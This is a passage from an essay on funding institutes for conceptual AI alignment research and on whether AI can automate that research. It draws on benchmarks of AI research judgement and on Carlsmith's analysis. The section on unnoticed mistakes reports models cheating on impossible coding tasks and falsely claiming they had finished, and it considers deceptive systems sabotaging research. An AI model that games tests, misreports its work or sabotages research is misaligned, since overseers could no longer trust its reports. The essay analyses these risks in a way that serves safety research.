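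A hostile host can stop an institute from spending money it already has, as Oxford's philosophy faculty did when it froze hiring at FHI. An endowment inside the same faculty would have been subject to the same freeze. An independent institute like IAS avoids this risk, but has to provide its own administration and can't offer researchers a university post.

A rich founder is not the same as an endowment either, as the software billionaire Larry Ellison's institute in Oxford, the Ellison Institute of Technology, shows. The University of Oxford's *A Grand Alliance* quotes Ellison describing a "long-term, strategic partnership" when the institute announced its alliance with the university. The institute's president, the medical scientist John Bell, left in September 2025 after clashing with Ellison and the chief operating officer over a alleged "downgraded vision". Cherwell's *Larry Ellison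 scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative* (2025) reports that Ellison had tightened his control and cut programmes, including work on preparing for pandemics. The number of projects fell from between 10 and 20 to a handful. Ellison had committed only £2 billion of a projected £10 billion over ten years.

Ellison kept investing in the institute. Times Higher Education's *Ellison invests a further £890 million in Oxford science campus* says the money would help create space for up to 7,000 employees, and Cherwell reports that the surviving projects are longer-term. Bell's departing statement was also friendly. But a scientist whose programme Ellison cut would have gained little from the institute's overall wealth. To protect researchers from such a change of mind, a donor has to hand the capital to independent trustees at the start. Few founders may want to give up that much control,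 especially in a field where the most useful work could change in two years.

### Have existing institutes taken on alignment?

Theory institutes have held meetings on AI safety, but none of the well-known ones seems to have created permanent posts in conceptual alignment research. The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley comes closest. Shafi Goldwasser directed it for several years before co-founding RESI. The institute hosts researchers for programmes that usually last a semester, and in April 2025 it held a workshop on safety guarantees for language models. Such meetings can introduce established theorists to alignment at little cost, but visitors then return to departments that may not reward them for continuing the work.

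IAS offers an older example of an institute hosting an unusual programme. After the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann built one of the first stored-program computers there, and a group of meteorologists used it to develop numerical weather forecasting. Both projects were very influential, but some of the institute's other professors disliked having engineers around, and the work depended heavily on von Neumann. The leading meteorologists moved to MIT in 1956, and IAS gave up the computer after von Neumann died in 1957. The institute's endowment gave it secure funding throughout, but this did not keep the programme going once its main supporter had gone.

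Perimeter is a more encouraging example. One of its nine research areas is quantum foundations, the study of what quantum theory means and which principles it rests on. For much of the twentieth century, physicists discouraged students from working on such questions, partly because experiments seemed unable to settle them. Perimeter gave people permanent jobs to study them, alongside colleagues in quantum information who could use some of the ideas. Conceptual alignment research could fit a similar arrangement, with theorists of agency working beside people who study learning or cryptography. Perimeter's researchers had the advantage of already agreeing on the equations of quantum mechanics, though they disagreed about what the equations meant.

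The people running an existing institute would also have to believe that the problem matters. Melanie Mitchell, a leading AI researcher and a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against the claim that AI poses an existential threat in a public debate in 2023. The institute could still hire people who disagree with her, and sceptical colleagues might improve their work. But alignment theorists would compete for posts with candidates from dozens of other subjects, and some of the people judging them would doubt the reason for doing the research.

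### Who would choose the permanent staff?

Flexner's first appointments at IAS, announced in 1932, were Einstein and the mathematician Oswald Veblen. Physicists and mathematicians already agreed on how to recognise good work, so Flexner, who was neither, could rely on their opinion. Agent foundations has no comparable agreement, as the conflicting expert reviews of MIRI's work showed.

Early hiring mistakes would last a long time. If 21 people held permanent posts for 30 years each, a vacancy would appear about every 17 months once the institute was full. The first group would also choose its successors and most of the visitors. An institute of that size could hire everyone who now works full-time on agent foundations and still have places left, and nobody outside would be well placed to judge which of them it should have rejected. The first group's shared assumptions could then shape the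 field for decades.

Appointing judges from mathematics, philosophy and computer science would make this less likely, because they could check proofs and notice when a theorist had reinvented something. But outside academics on FHI's early appointment panels increased the pressure to hire people with conventional publications, and an endowed institute would exist partly to relieve that pressure. The judges would need to assess a few pieces of work closely and ask candidates to explain their failed ideas as well as their successful ones.

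An institute could also make most of its posts temporary. If it had seven permanent staff and 14 researchers on three-year terms, it could host 70 visitors over 15 years and try many approaches rather than rely entirely on the founders' taste. The permanent staff would provide the continuity that independent theorists lack, and could finish a project after a visitor left. But visitors would still need jobs afterwards, so they would have reason to write papers that other employers recognised. Renewable five-year terms would reduce that pressure, but the institute would then have to decide whether a researcher who had proved no theorem in five years was failing or had chosen a hard question.

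## Can AI systems do the work instead?

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but there is much less evidence that they can find or recognise the right definitions. A few experts directing AI could therefore develop far more theory than before. The experts' judgement would probably limit the pace, at least until AI systems' judgement improves.

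### What AI can prove

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread, and many people considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

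The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls their solution stronger than the one OpenAI released in September. Together with OpenAI's 372 results in October and the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, it leaves little doubt that AI can do advanced mathematics once somebody has stated the problem.

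AI helped Alpöge with ideas as well as details. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he chose two ideas to combine and guided Claude to a suitable setting for them. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", with suggestions that left him in awe.

But people don't yet understand the proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians may well simplify it. Understanding the proof matters more in conceptual alignment research than in number theory, because MIRI wanted its theorems to make people less confused. A proof that nobody can follow shows that a statement is true but doesn't reduce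 that confusion.

### Four steps of conceptual research

Conceptual research involves more than proofs. The history of logical induction shows four steps, and a computer can fully check only one of them.

| Step | Example from logical induction | What a computer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a confusion | What does "one in ten" describe when a digit of π is already fixed? | Nothing |
| Proposing a definition | No efficient trader can exploit the reasoner's prices | Whether the definition is precise |
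| Proving consequences | The prices converge | Every step |
| Judging the definition | Is this the standard that alignment needs? | Nothing |

The Riemann proof is evidence about the third step. Experts had already vetted the exact statement of the hypothesis, and the Lean community used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proved that same statement. Alignment theorists, by contrast, have not agreed on a statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe.

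Claude's contributions to the proof also give some reason for optimism about the second step, because they show that a model can come up with surprising ideas. But the goal was fixed, and Alpöge could tell the ideas had worked when the proof was complete. Someone who proposes a definition of agency gets no such confirmation. There is even less evidence that models can notice confusions, because researchers usually test them on questions that people have already chosen.

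Researchers have begun to measure the fourth step. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three tests:

- Models rate arguments against 560 short texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. They score well if their ratings match those of human experts.
- Models give probabilities or preferences, which should be consistent. For example, they should never consider "A and B" more likely than A.
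- Models answer 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone has predicted their behaviour, or in which they interact with near copies of themselves.

The third test covers problems that agent foundations researchers have studied for years, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. The first test is harder and counts for 60% of the index. Experts disagree with one another to some extent, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even ideal ratings would score only about 85 out of 100. That puts the ceiling for the whole index at

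0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Emery Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start reaching the ceiling on the first test about a year later. However, Cooper rated nearly all of the 1,461 arguments, so a high score mostly means agreeing with one person, though other experts who rated some of the same arguments agreed with Cooper fairly well. Finding the flaw in a short argument is also easier than deciding whether a new definition deserves five years of work.

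Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human experts. The experts reached that level of agreement only after discussing their differences, and *TASTE* includes only the comparisons about which they felt strongly. The proposals were for empirical work, and experts might agree even less about theory, as they did when they reviewed MIRI's agenda.

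Training on past judgements can help AI models judge research ideas. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at sorting management research ideas into four levels of quality. Models trained on journals' publication decisions did better. Alignment theory has few such decisions, and a model trained on them might also learn the journals' reluctance to publish unusual work.

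### How well do models choose experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a related skill, deciding what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Its eight tasks come from AI development and include choosing training data and protecting models against hostile prompts. The tested model describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The score therefore depends little on how well the tested model can program. Each run gets up to 40 hours on a single powerful chip.

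Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task and no AI help in designing experiments. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each model needed to match the best human attempt. If the expert reached a score after 40 hours and a model after 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

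This is impressive, but it bears only partly on conceptual judgement, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and gave the models a score to improve, while a theorist working on the definition of a goal has no score even in principle. When they hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the human experts used for comparison could see their scores.

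Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how original they were. Most tuned a known method or combined several, a few changed one substantially, and none contained a wholly new component. But none of the human experts' submissions contained a wholly new component either, so the tasks may not have called for invention, and the result doesn't show that models are incapable of it.

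### Why mistakes could pass unnoticed

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. They can check some work just by seeing whether a number has improved. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they can rely on experiments or proofs. They can check conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, which has settled far fewer disputes in philosophy and politics than experiments have in physics. Carlsmith's examples include the logical induction paper, whose proofs leave open whether its definition is the right one.

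Developers need examples and feedback to train an AI system to do good research. If people can't reliably tell good conceptual work from bad, they will reward some work that only looks good. The system's errors would then go unnoticed even without deception. A deceptive system could also sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why an AI system's errors may be harder to catch than a person's. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems can also make mistakes that no person would, and reviewers don't think to look for them. Copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence. If three independent arguments for a system's safety each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong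 is 0.1%. If all three depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%.

Models already misreport their work. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Researchers could catch this because they knew nobody could complete the tasks. They would find it much harder to catch a model overstating the merits of a definition. Scientists usually find such errors later, but developers who trusted a mistaken safety argument might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

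### The case for automating it anyway

Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, and suggests automating empirical alignment research first. Developers could then use large amounts of this automated research to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI systems help people who missed the mistakes to find them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.

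The plan uses AI to make AI research trustworthy, which may sound circular. Carlsmith replies that people can build an AI system that does physics without doing much physics themselves, and the same may be true of conceptual research. The plan's weaker point is that a method that finds planted mistakes may not find the mistakes an AI system makes on a question nobody has answered.

AI agents have already done some of the empirical work. Anthropic used them to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure and called the results "early positive signals". It measured success with tests that only approximate real behaviour, and did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. These results give little evidence about whether agents can do theoretical work, for which no comparable tests exist.

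Resolution is betting that theory will make more automation possible. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when deciding which automated research is promising. In an interview with Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving argued that theory may be unusually easy to automate because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. Resolution plans to use both theory and experiments to screen out false progress, and to have models from different companies check one another's work.

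A calculation shows why several filters could help. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 definitions, of which ten are good, and a human reviewer accepts nine of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Suppose also that asking for a proof of some desirable property eliminates 90% of the bad definitions and none of the good ones, and that an experiment does the same.

| Filters | Good definitions accepted | Bad definitions accepted | Share that are good |
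|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Proof and reviewer | 9 | about 10 | 48% |
| Proof, experiment and reviewer | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

This works only if the filters make different mistakes. If the bad definitions that fool the reviewer also pass the proof and the experiment, the reviewer will still accept 99 of them, and the extra filters will only make people more confident. Resolution's founders acknowledge much of this difficulty. They expect their proofs to cover only simplified cases, say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and are not confident that automation will work in time. Irving also co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*.

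### Would a few experts be enough?

The answer depends on how much of the work needs human judgement. If that share is s, and AI makes everything else k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

Suppose AI makes every part of a theorist's work except judgement 100 times faster. If judgement now takes up 30% of their time, ten theorists could do the work of about 33. If it takes up 80%, they could do the work of only about 12. Nobody has measured this share for agent foundations, but it is probably large, since researchers studied how to reason about unproved mathematics for decades before anyone found the definition behind logical induction.

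AI could speed up some of the judging too. Theorists often reject a definition because it has an absurd consequence, which a model might find in an afternoon. If AI cut each test of a definition from a year to a month, finding the right one among ten would take 5.5 months on average instead of 5.5 years. A small group could then rule out many more ideas than MIRI's team could.

A few experts might also have far more to read. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda. At that rate, someone working 1,800 hours a year could assess 18 agendas, and AI systems could produce many more. The experts would also apply the same tastes to everything the systems produced, so if they all disliked a good idea, it would have no other reviewers.

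Automation therefore makes experienced theorists more valuable, and Resolution already considers them scarce. It plans to give its experts many chances to use their judgement and to record their choices so that models can learn from them. Its founders write that people acquire this judgement through long experience and close mentoring, but they don't plan to take on beginners who need much mentoring. If AI also takes over the simpler proofs on which beginners used to practise, other organisations will have to find new ways to train the people who check the AI's work.
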